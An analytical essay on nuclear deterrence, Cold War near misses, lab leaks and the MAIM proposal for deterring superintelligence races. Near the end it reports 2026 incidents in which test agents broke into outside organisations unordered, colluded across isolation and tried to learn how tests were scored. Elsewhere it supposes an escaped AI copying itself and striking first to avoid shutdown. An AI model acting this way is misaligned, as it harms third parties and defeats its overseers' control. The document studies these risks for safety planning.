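In the 1950s many politicians and writers thought that nuclear weapons on both sides would prevent war more or less automatically. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, disagreed in an article of January 1959 that The Defense Post (2024) describes as an instant sensation. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), the RAND version of the article, distinguished the ability to strike first from the ability to strike second. A country with many bombers might still be unable to retaliate, because a surprise attack could destroy them on the ground.

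One journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Russia with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter imagined the bombers at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything short of a direct hit. He estimated that a bomber's chance of surviving an attack by ten thousand missiles was about one in a million.

Surviving an attack was only one of the six hurdles he listed. A retaliatory force must also operate safely and affordably for years in peacetime, receive the order to strike back, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. If each weapon has an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, those chances multiply, and only about a third of the force would destroy its targets.

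Wohlstetter found no single remedy. The average American bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time, and often without bombs, though many people believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air and ready for combat. Spreading bombers over more bases helped for a while, but an extra base cost the United States much more than an extra missile cost the Soviet Union.

The United States therefore combined several measures. The air force kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes, dispersed some of them, and flew a few with bombs on board. In November 1960 the submarine *George Washington* left on its first patrol with sixteen Polaris missiles. It was hard to send orders to submarines, but it was also hard for an enemy to find and destroy them. The Soviet Union later built its own missile submarines and mobile launchers. Once each side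 had a secure second-strike capability, neither could hope to win by attacking first.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* agreed with Wohlstetter that deterrence depends on the force left after an attack, but concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". This suited the air force, which wanted more bombers. However, a very large force may look to the enemy like preparation for a first strike, which gives him a reason to attack early. Submarines were better for both sides because their early missiles were too inaccurate to destroy protected missile sites.

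### One war plan and many allies

Through the 1950s the American air force and navy planned their nuclear strikes separately and often chose the same targets. In December 1960 they completed the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which put all their strikes on one schedule. In a full-strength attack, the United States would have used more than 3,000 weapons against the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and killed hundreds of millions of people. The plan's options varied mainly with how much warning the Americans had. General David Shoup, the commander of the Marines, objected to killing Chinese people in a war that might not involve China, but planners could not easily remove China from the plan.

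A rigid plan has some value as a deterrent, since a president with few decisions to make is more likely to carry it out. But it can deter only the largest attacks. Soviet leaders could reasonably doubt that a president would kill hundreds of millions of people, and expose American cities to retaliation, over a blockade of Berlin. Kennedy's officials added options from 1962, including some that spared China, though even the smaller options were for enormous attacks.

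America's allies had the same doubt. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, did not believe that an American president would trade New York for Paris, and France built its own bomb. American officials first proposed a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, but few governments liked the idea. In December 1966 NATO instead set up the Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers discussed numbers of weapons, targets and when NATO might use them. In 1969 the ministers agreed on guidelines for using short-range nuclear weapons before an enemy did. France did not join the group. The American president kept control of American weapons, but West Germany got a say in nuclear policy without getting a bomb.

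Denis Healey, the British defence secretary who helped start the Nuclear Planning Group, later wrote that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, while the Europeans needed 95 per cent to feel safe. His claim about the Russians fits the inequality. With p at 0.05 and G at 10, the attacker holds back if his loss from retaliation would exceed 200, and his loss in a nuclear war would be much larger. The group probably changed few minds in Moscow. It mostly reassured the European allies, giving them a reason to keep relying on the American threat, and it cost almost nothing.

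### Did deterrence keep the peace?

In a 1986 article, the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945 the "long peace" because the great powers had not fought each other directly. He credited this partly to nuclear weapons, but also to the simplicity of a world with two main powers, the spy satellites that let each watch the other, and unwritten rules such as staying out of the other's sphere of influence. The political scientist John Mueller replied in 1988 that nuclear weapons were irrelevant, because leaders who remembered two world wars did not want a third.

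Other scholars doubt that the long peace needs a special explanation. Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) treats it as part of a much longer decline in violence, which he does not attribute mainly to nuclear weapons. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb objected that a few quiet decades are little evidence of a decline, because very large wars are so rare and so much deadlier than the rest. If a war on the scale of the world wars broke out at random once a century on average, the chance of having none in eighty years would be e^−0.8, or about 45 per cent.

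In 2018, Aaron Clauset used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to test whether the relative calm since 1945 is a real trend. He found that it could easily be due to chance, and that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller reports that countries used force against each other more often during the Cold War and less often after it, but that there was no lasting decline in how deadly wars became.

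Cirillo, Taleb and Clauset have a stronger argument than Pinker about what the data can prove. But failing to detect a change does not show that nothing changed, and most wars in these data sets involved no nuclear threat. The statistics therefore cannot show whether nuclear weapons kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting.

Individual cases are a little more informative. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 although Israel probably had nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. The attackers judged, correctly, that their opponents would not use nuclear weapons in response to attacks with limited aims. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, fear of nuclear war made both Kennedy and Khrushchev more cautious as the crisis went on. Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear crises, warns against concluding that they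 had the situation under control. American officials planning an invasion of Cuba didn't know that Soviet troops there already had short-range nuclear weapons, so those weapons could not deter them.

Deterrence probably helped to prevent a deliberate attack, but luck helped too, and the false alarms of the period support Pelopidas's view. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider nuclear deterrence almost certain to fail in the long run. Their conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying above some minimum. At half a per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure over a century is 39 per cent. If governments keep reducing the yearly risk, the cumulative chance of failure may never approach certainty.

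The conditions for deterrence still hold for nuclear war itself, but they are getting harder to maintain. The United States now has to deter both Russia and a growing Chinese force. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile missiles or make missile defence nearly perfect. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts. Even if he is right, a government that believes its missiles are vulnerable may launch them too quickly in a crisis.

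### Pathogens and the unknown attacker

Investigators have often been slow to trace the source of biological attacks and accidents. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI named an army scientist, Bruce Ivins, only in 2008, after he had killed himself. A panel of the US National Academies later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American experts argued about the cause until President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

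Sometimes nobody notices an attack. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of its building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and neighbours complained only about the smell. The cult also expected the world to end, so threatening its future would have done little to deter it.

Governments have more to lose, because a state that released a contagious pathogen might infect its own people and would risk retaliation if anyone traced the release. Threatening states with retaliation is therefore worthwhile, and better forensic work would strengthen the threat. For instance, researchers are developing software that compares an altered DNA sequence with the habits of known laboratories. It may give investigators a lead, but a president would want better evidence than a probable match before ordering a military strike.

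Denial is more promising against a small group that expects to stay hidden or to die. Good air filtration, early detection and quick vaccines reduce the harm a release can do even if p is zero. They also help against natural outbreaks.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence for AI. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics.

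The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. A country that had it first might invent weapons that overcame everyone else's nuclear deterrent, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rival governments would find either prospect intolerable and would threaten to sabotage the project. If each government expects this, all should be deterred from seeking dominance.

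The saboteur would climb an "escalation ladder", beginning with covert interference, such as corrupting a training run, and moving on to open cyberattacks. If those failed, the saboteur could strike data centres with missiles and eventually attack targets unrelated to AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds energy supplies to the list of targets. The proposal also calls for talks about where the limits lie, for data centres far from cities, and eventually for inspections.

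MAIM assumes that a lead in AI can turn into lasting dominance, and that rivals will notice in time and be able and willing to act. Unlike nuclear deterrence, it does not depend on identifying an attacker or being able to retaliate after an attack, because the saboteur acts before any attack and can ruin a training run without anyone knowing who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject criticism that judges MAIM by comparison with mutual assured destruction, and compare it instead with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

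Because Iran had no nuclear weapons, that comparison leaves doubt about whether a state would be willing to attack a nuclear-armed rival. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow, but they did not attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. The United States hadn't attacked the Soviet programme before the first Soviet test in 1949 either. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, unless the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise suggests that a government that feared for its survival might accept a risk of nuclear war.

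### Where is the line, and who can see it?

A nuclear explosion is an obvious red line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list such a line first among the things that nuclear deterrence has and MAIM lacks. Hendrycks proposes a line at "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that this line is too late and too blurred. AI already helps programmers and will gradually take over their work, so a government could approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. Foreign spies have to judge all this from outside. Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular, because a government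 is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have said they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how devastating, and nobody has taken down the power grid. They add that most forecasts put months or years between recursion and superintelligence, which is enough time to act.

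Their example fits badly, however. When a power grid fails, everyone knows within minutes, and the only uncertainty is about the reply. In an AI race, the forbidden act is hard to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) lists chips, computing power and data centres as the things intelligence agencies can watch most easily, but points out that better algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek's strong but cheap model surprised officials in Washington in January 2025. Spies might also see a large purchase of chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for dominance.

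### Can sabotage stop a project?

Hendrycks and Khoja point to data centres that are too large and hot to hide underground, lax security at most laboratories, and a fragile supply chain for advanced chips. These are real weaknesses, but MIRI expects attacks on them to cause only delay. Developers save copies of a model as it trains and can return to an earlier one after sabotage. Their computers are spread over many sites and differ in design, so a single computer worm is unlikely to ruin them all. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran, probably reached about 11 per cent of the ones it could have hit. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept building.

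The threat of delay is a weak deterrent to a government that expects an enormous prize. Suppose the government values victory at 1,000 and its project costs 50. If s is the chance that sabotage stops the project for good, the government will race as long as (1 − s) × 1,000 is more than 50. Sabotage would therefore need a more than 95 per cent chance of success to deter it. In the nuclear example, a 10 per cent chance of punishment was enough because the attacker stood to lose things he already had. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise this objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, arguing that a government that gives up its project loses what sabotage would take from it.

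Hendrycks and Khoja concede that such a rival might race anyway. They think MAIM would still be useful, since the rival would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. But protection can undermine the scheme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that security at the main projects would need to keep out terrorists and criminals while still letting foreign governments monitor and sabotage the work. That level would be hard for a company to aim for, and the thefts that worry governments give it a strong reason to aim higher. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would be left.

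### Reasons to strike early

A government with secure submarines can wait when it receives a doubtful warning, because it will still be able to retaliate later. Under MAIM, a government that waits may lose its chance to act. AI Frontiers describes a spiral that could follow, in which each side fears that the other will attack if it seems close to success, so each wants to attack first. Taiwan makes this worse, because it produces much of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

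Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics wrongly blame these dangers on MAIM, because any race to superintelligence would create them. They are right that the fear would exist without the doctrine, but there is little evidence that open threats would calm it.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the danger of losing control of AI couldn't restrain the racers by itself once a race has begun. In a simplified version of his argument, whoever deploys first wins 100, with a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which each side loses 1,000. The expected results for one side are as follows.

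- Going first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120
- Coming second: −0.2 × 1,000 = −200
- Nobody deploys: 0

Going first is worth 80 more than coming second, even if the harm from a disaster is set at 10,000, because the same harm is subtracted from both payoffs. A country can avoid nuclear retaliation by not attacking, but a country that holds back in an AI race still suffers if its rival's system goes wrong.

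In the third line, however, a government that trusts its rival to wait does best by waiting too. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the risk from AI outweighs the advantage of going first. Their model covers the choice before a race starts, whereas Tan's assumes that the rival is already accelerating. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders still have more to gain from reassuring China than Tan's model implies.

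MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning about how governments might behave than as a plan for keeping them at peace. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. The threat would then have a visible trigger, though governments would have to give up some useful AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose relying less on stopping rivals and more on being able to withstand their AI-enabled forces. This is close to Wohlstetter's advice, and it gives a government less reason to strike early.

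### Accidents and losses of control

Threats cannot deter an accident, such as a virus escaping or a warning computer failing, but they can influence the people who decide how carefully to run a laboratory. Tan proposes making AI developers liable for all the harm they might cause. That might make them more careful, but he accepts that nobody could collect damages after a disaster that ended civilisation. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, recommends preparing to recover from accidents, based on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems will sometimes fail however carefully people run them.

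Threatening an AI system that has escaped control is no more likely to work. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system could copy itself across the internet, so a strike on any one data centre would pose little threat to it. If it expected people to shut it down, it might also have a reason to act against them first.

An accident can also look like an attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had ordered them to. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July, according to its technical report of August 2026. If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, officials in Beijing might have spent that week deciding whether the intrusion was a mistake or the first step in an escalation.

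## What did nuclear accidents and false alarms teach about safety?

During the Cold War, the people in charge of nuclear weapons dealt with crashed bombers, faulty computers and exercises that resembled preparations for war. A near miss is an accident or false alarm that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. Historians know roughly what failed and what prevented a catastrophe in five near misses between 1961 and 1983, although they disagree about how close some of them came.

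### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after a fuel leak. It was on airborne alert, flying armed in case of a surprise attack. Three of the eight crew died, and both bombs fell out. Each had a yield of about four megatons, some 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, describes what happened to one of the bombs as it fell, using a film and an accident review from Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. A pin, which the crew could pull with a cord from the cockpit, kept the bomb's generator from working. The aircraft twisted as it broke up and pulled the pin out. The generator then supplied power, the pressure switches and timer operated, and the parachute opened. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to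 fire. It did not explode because the ready-safe switch, which needed a 28-volt signal from the cockpit, was still on "safe".

The second bomb fell into a muddy field without a parachute, its pin still in place. According to Wikipedia's *1961 Goldsboro B-52 crash*, the disposal officer, Jack ReVelle, found its switch on "arm", though the impact may have moved it. If the impact didn't, the second bomb's switch had failed and its pin prevented a detonation, while the first bomb had lost its pin and was saved by its switch.

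Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* also quotes his conclusion that this type of bomb was not safe enough to carry on airborne alert. According to the Sandia film, the same kind of switch had operated by accident on some 30 other occasions, though an engineer in the film mentions the more reassuring interpretation that the bomb worked as designed. Those 30 incidents don't establish a probability, because no source gives the number of flights they came from, but they make it hard to regard the switch as a reliable last defence.

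### The submarine B-59, 1962

Four Soviet submarines left for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, at the height of the missile crisis, American ships were dropping small practice charges to make one of the submarines, B-59, surface. The Americans did not know about the torpedo.

*The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) contains the best-known account, by Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team. Orlov recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, exhausted and out of touch with Moscow, ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo while the submarine was still underwater. Savitsky then consulted the brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, and the political officer, and decided to surface.

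The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the most dangerous moment later, relying partly on Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines. In Ketov's version, B-59 had already surfaced when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their cannon close by. Savitsky thought the war had started. He called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

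Neither account is very reliable. Ketov was not on board, and Arkhipov's only public talk about the incident, in 1997, described what a captain might have done but did not mention any nuclear order or his own part. Peace News points out that two more officers from B-59 remembered an order given under water. However, Wikipedia's *Soviet submarine B-59* notes that other commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given one, and that all three senior officers had to agree before a launch.

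Savitsky probably called for the torpedo, since several of his officers said so. In Orlov's account, Savitsky controlled his anger and decided to surface after consulting the two other officers. Arkhipov called him back only in Ketov's account. The witnesses' accounts therefore don't fully support the popular story that one man's vote prevented a nuclear war. Rules mattered on at least one of the other submarines, where, according to the National Security Archive, a security officer warned Captain Nikolai Shumkov that he could not arm his torpedo without permission from headquarters.

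### False alerts at NORAD, 1979–80

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at bomber force headquarters. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the alert lasted six minutes, by which time satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles.

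According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live display. Newspapers reported that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the paper calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Afterwards, NORAD kept such exercises off the main system.

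The next failure had a different cause. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages reporting that zero missiles had been launched. On 3 June 1980 some of the zeros changed to twos, so commanders saw warnings of 2 and then 200 incoming submarine missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The error recurred on 6 June, and the Pentagon blamed a 46-cent computer chip. There had also been a smaller false alert on 28 May. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes another on 3 October 1979, when a warning system reported a missile launch off Oregon. Including the failure described earlier, there were five false alerts in about eight months.

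During one false alarm, William Odom, a military assistant at the White House, called Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive links the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

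Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts but said that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. The safeguards worked each time because officers compared the computers' messages with what the satellites and radars had detected. But the officers had little time to check. Brzezinski estimated that a president would have three to seven minutes to decide on retaliation. The American war plan had recently gained an option to launch missiles while an attack was under way, and Odom argued against it in the autumn of 1979. National Security Archive (2019) reports that he thought the warning systems were not good enough and that the American missiles would hit empty silos.

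### Two alarms in the autumn of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signaled that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radar then detected no missiles. Soviet investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

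Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought the false alarm Petrov received was the closest the world had come to an accidental nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that one officer could not have started or prevented such a war, because retaliation required confirmation from several sources. Petrov could not launch anything, but he could have reported the alarm as a real attack. Soviet leaders were nervous, three weeks after one of their fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, and nobody knows how long they would have waited for radar to confirm it.

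In November 1983, NATO staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, and such an exercise could look like one even though no equipment had failed. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that Soviet commanders in East Germany put fighter-bombers with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air force in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity and advised his commander not to raise the American alert in response.

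American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not expected war. In 1990 a board that advised the president on intelligence disagreed and thought the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders knew Able Archer was an exercise and that the war scare is largely a myth. The loaded aircraft are hard to dismiss as evidence of what local forces did, but they don't show what leaders in Moscow believed. Perroots's restraint was sensible whether or not those leaders feared an attack.

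### Locks, pairs of people and safer bombs

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. According to Bellovin (2004), the original motive was to control America's own allies, whose aircraft in Europe carried American bombs. Sandia demonstrated a lock to Congress in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and officials changed "prohibited" in the name to "permissive" to make it more acceptable to officers. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave him a set of options (Executive Office of the President, *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160*, 1962), and Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe in June 1962. The programme had the highest national priority by 1963 (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest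 National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963).

American forces at home and at sea took much longer to control their nuclear weapons with codes. O'Donnell repeats Blair's claim that the Strategic Air Command set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The air force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. The navy's missile submarines could launch without a code from outside the boat until 1997, 35 years after Kennedy's order.

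The two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, was easier to introduce. Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation recommended it in 1958, and the air force adopted it within a few years. In a Minuteman control centre, two officers must turn keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both. Although the rule required more staff, it seems to have met little resistance, probably because it did not delay a launch.

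Codes and second guards do little to make a bomb safe in a crash. In 1968 the Pentagon required that a weapon have less than one chance in a billion of producing a nuclear explosion by itself during its normal life, and less than one in a million in an accident such as a fire or crash. Engineers could not crash a million bombs to check, so they needed a design whose safety they could demonstrate from how its parts behave. At Goldsboro, any stray 28-volt current might have closed the switch. Sandia's new "strong link" unlocked only for a long, unusual pattern of electrical pulses that damaged wiring would almost never produce. A "weak link" beside it was built to fail in a fire before the strong link could melt, disabling the bomb.

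The first bomb with the full safety design entered service in 1977. Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, spent years trying to get the older weapons refitted or retired, but military officials preferred to spend the money on new ones. The Defense Secretary did not remove one of the most worrying weapons, a short-range missile, from bombers on alert until 1990, when Congress and outside physicists were asking about safety.

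Ending airborne alert flights removed the danger that one would crash. A bomber crashed in Spain in January 1966 and scattered plutonium. Robert McNamara, then Defense Secretary, proposed ending the flights that year, but the Joint Chiefs and the Strategic Air Command resisted and agreed only to reduce their number. Another bomber crashed in Greenland in January 1968, and the flights stopped within days, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). McNamara had known about Goldsboro all along, and in January 1963 he told American officials that the bomb had failed to explode only "by the slightest margin of chance". The Pentagon acted faster after the two crashes abroad, which it could not keep secret.

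### Do safeguards fail together?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one fault leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safeguards can even make the system more complex and harder to understand.

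A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training, and junior staff who could stop an operation. In their view, good organisation can largely make up for complexity.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces. He expected the evidence to favour the Berkeley group, because nobody had a stronger reason to be careful than those forces, but he found more near misses than he expected and more support for Perrow. The bomber that crashed in Greenland is a good example. It was monitoring the early-warning radar at Thule so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant an attack or a broken line. It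 crashed after foam cushions that a crew member had put near a heating vent caught fire. If the bomber had hit the radar and its bombs had exploded, a flight intended to prevent a false alarm would have produced the signs of a Soviet attack.

Backups are less useful than they look if one event can disable several of them. Suppose two safeguards each fail in one accident out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one accident out of 10,000. But if one accident in 1,000 is violent enough to disable both, both fail in about one accident out of 900. At Goldsboro, the pressure switches, timer and parachute gave no protection once the pin was out, because engineers had designed them to operate when a bomb fell from an aircraft.

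Sagan also argued that organisations hide their mistakes, or blame them on something small, and so learn less than they could. The 46-cent chip was a convenient explanation, but the suspected circuit worked when NORAD tested it. Soviet submarine commanders left the incident on B-59 out of their draft report of December 1962 and tried to keep it quiet for almost 40 years. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook up to date.

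La Porte replied that the two theories are not really rivals, and that the nuclear forces Sagan studied had avoided an accidental nuclear explosion. The same event can support either side, because a near miss is both a failure and a recovery. Sagan has the better evidence on secrecy. But the recoveries at NORAD and in Petrov's bunker owed a lot to what the Berkeley group recommended, which was a trained person who had a second, independent source of information and was willing to doubt the first.

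### What can 81 quiet years prove?

There has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945. If the risk is *p* every year, the chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 clear years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3.6% | 5% |

Statisticians conventionally reject an estimate if it would make the observed outcome less than 5 per cent likely. By that test, the absence of nuclear war so far rules out only yearly risks above about 3.6 per cent. A risk of 1 per cent a year is well within that limit, but it gives a better than even chance of nuclear war within 70 years. The true risk also varies over time, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in an ordinary week.

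Even this may give the record too much weight. If 100 worlds had a yearly risk of nuclear war of 3 per cent and another 100 had a risk of 0.1 per cent, about 8 of the first group and 92 of the second would have had no nuclear war after 81 years. If such a war left nobody to study the past, every historian in every surviving world would see a clear record, including those in the eight high-risk worlds. They could not tell from that record alone which group they were in. The argument is weaker if many people would survive a nuclear war, as most studies assume, because the survivors could write about it.

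We can learn more from near misses because people survive to count them, but we still have to guess how likely each one was to end in war. If each of the five false alerts of 1979–80 had a one in 100 chance of doing so, the combined risk over those eight months was about 5 per cent; at one in 10,000, it was 0.05 per cent. Investigating near misses is useful in practice because better records of what each officer saw and intended would narrow that range.

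### Sharing safety with a rival

The United States is safer if Soviet or Chinese weapons are also hard to set off by accident. Hatz summarises a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who compared cases in which the United States helped the Soviet Union, Russia and China with nuclear safety and cases in which it did not. Ding found that whether it helped depended mostly on the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. A simple idea can be passed on in a conversation, but sharing a complex device takes long technical cooperation, during which each side risks revealing secrets about its own weapons.

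The history of PALs fits this fairly well. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, partly to let Soviet officials know about them. The idea of a coded lock revealed very little about American bombs. In the 1990s American and Russian laboratories worked together for years on guarding nuclear material and got to know each other well. But the United States declined to share the details of PALs with China, and exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories collapsed in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing weapon designs.

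Some researchers now propose "permissive action links for AI", which would stop people from using a dangerous model without permission. Ding's findings suggest that American and Chinese developers could probably tell each other what went wrong in an accident, or which tests they find useful. Collaborating on a lock built into a model would be much harder, because it might expose how the model works and how its owner protects it.

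### Laboratory leaks

In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the same building. In 2004 the SARS virus infected two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing and spread to seven other people, one of whom died. Investigators suspected that a chemical treatment had failed to kill virus that staff then handled as if it were dead. The safety of everyone who handled the samples depended on that one treatment, much as the safeguards at Goldsboro depended on one pin. A second team can check by a different method that the virus is dead before anyone takes samples to a less secure room.

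After the Birmingham leak, laboratories around the world destroyed or gave up their smallpox stocks, and since the mid-1980s only two, in the United States and Russia, have officially kept the virus. As with the end of airborne alert, each laboratory that stops working with a pathogen removes a source of accidents, whereas another filter or alarm only makes an accident less likely. However, closing off this work also means less research. Regulators could also set a limit on accidents, as the Pentagon did in 1968, but biosafety rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures instead. To tell whether a laboratory met such a limit, regulators would need good reports of small accidents, which they lack.

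### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured hacking tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. NORAD had the same kind of failure in 1979, when a simulation got into a live system. Developers run these tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, so the tests need strong barriers, and someone other than the tests' designers should check them.

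Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The messages are the most important finding for planning safeguards, because they show that these agents did not act independently, as a developer assumes when relying on one agent to catch another's mistakes.

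In response, OpenAI paused some training, and Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. These changes came faster than most of the nuclear remedies, perhaps because the victims were outsiders and the incidents became public. Near misses that stay inside a company are easier to hide. California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, but a company still has to notice an incident and decide that it counts. American aviation deals with this problem by giving pilots some protection from penalties if they report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them.

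### Who decides on nuclear use?

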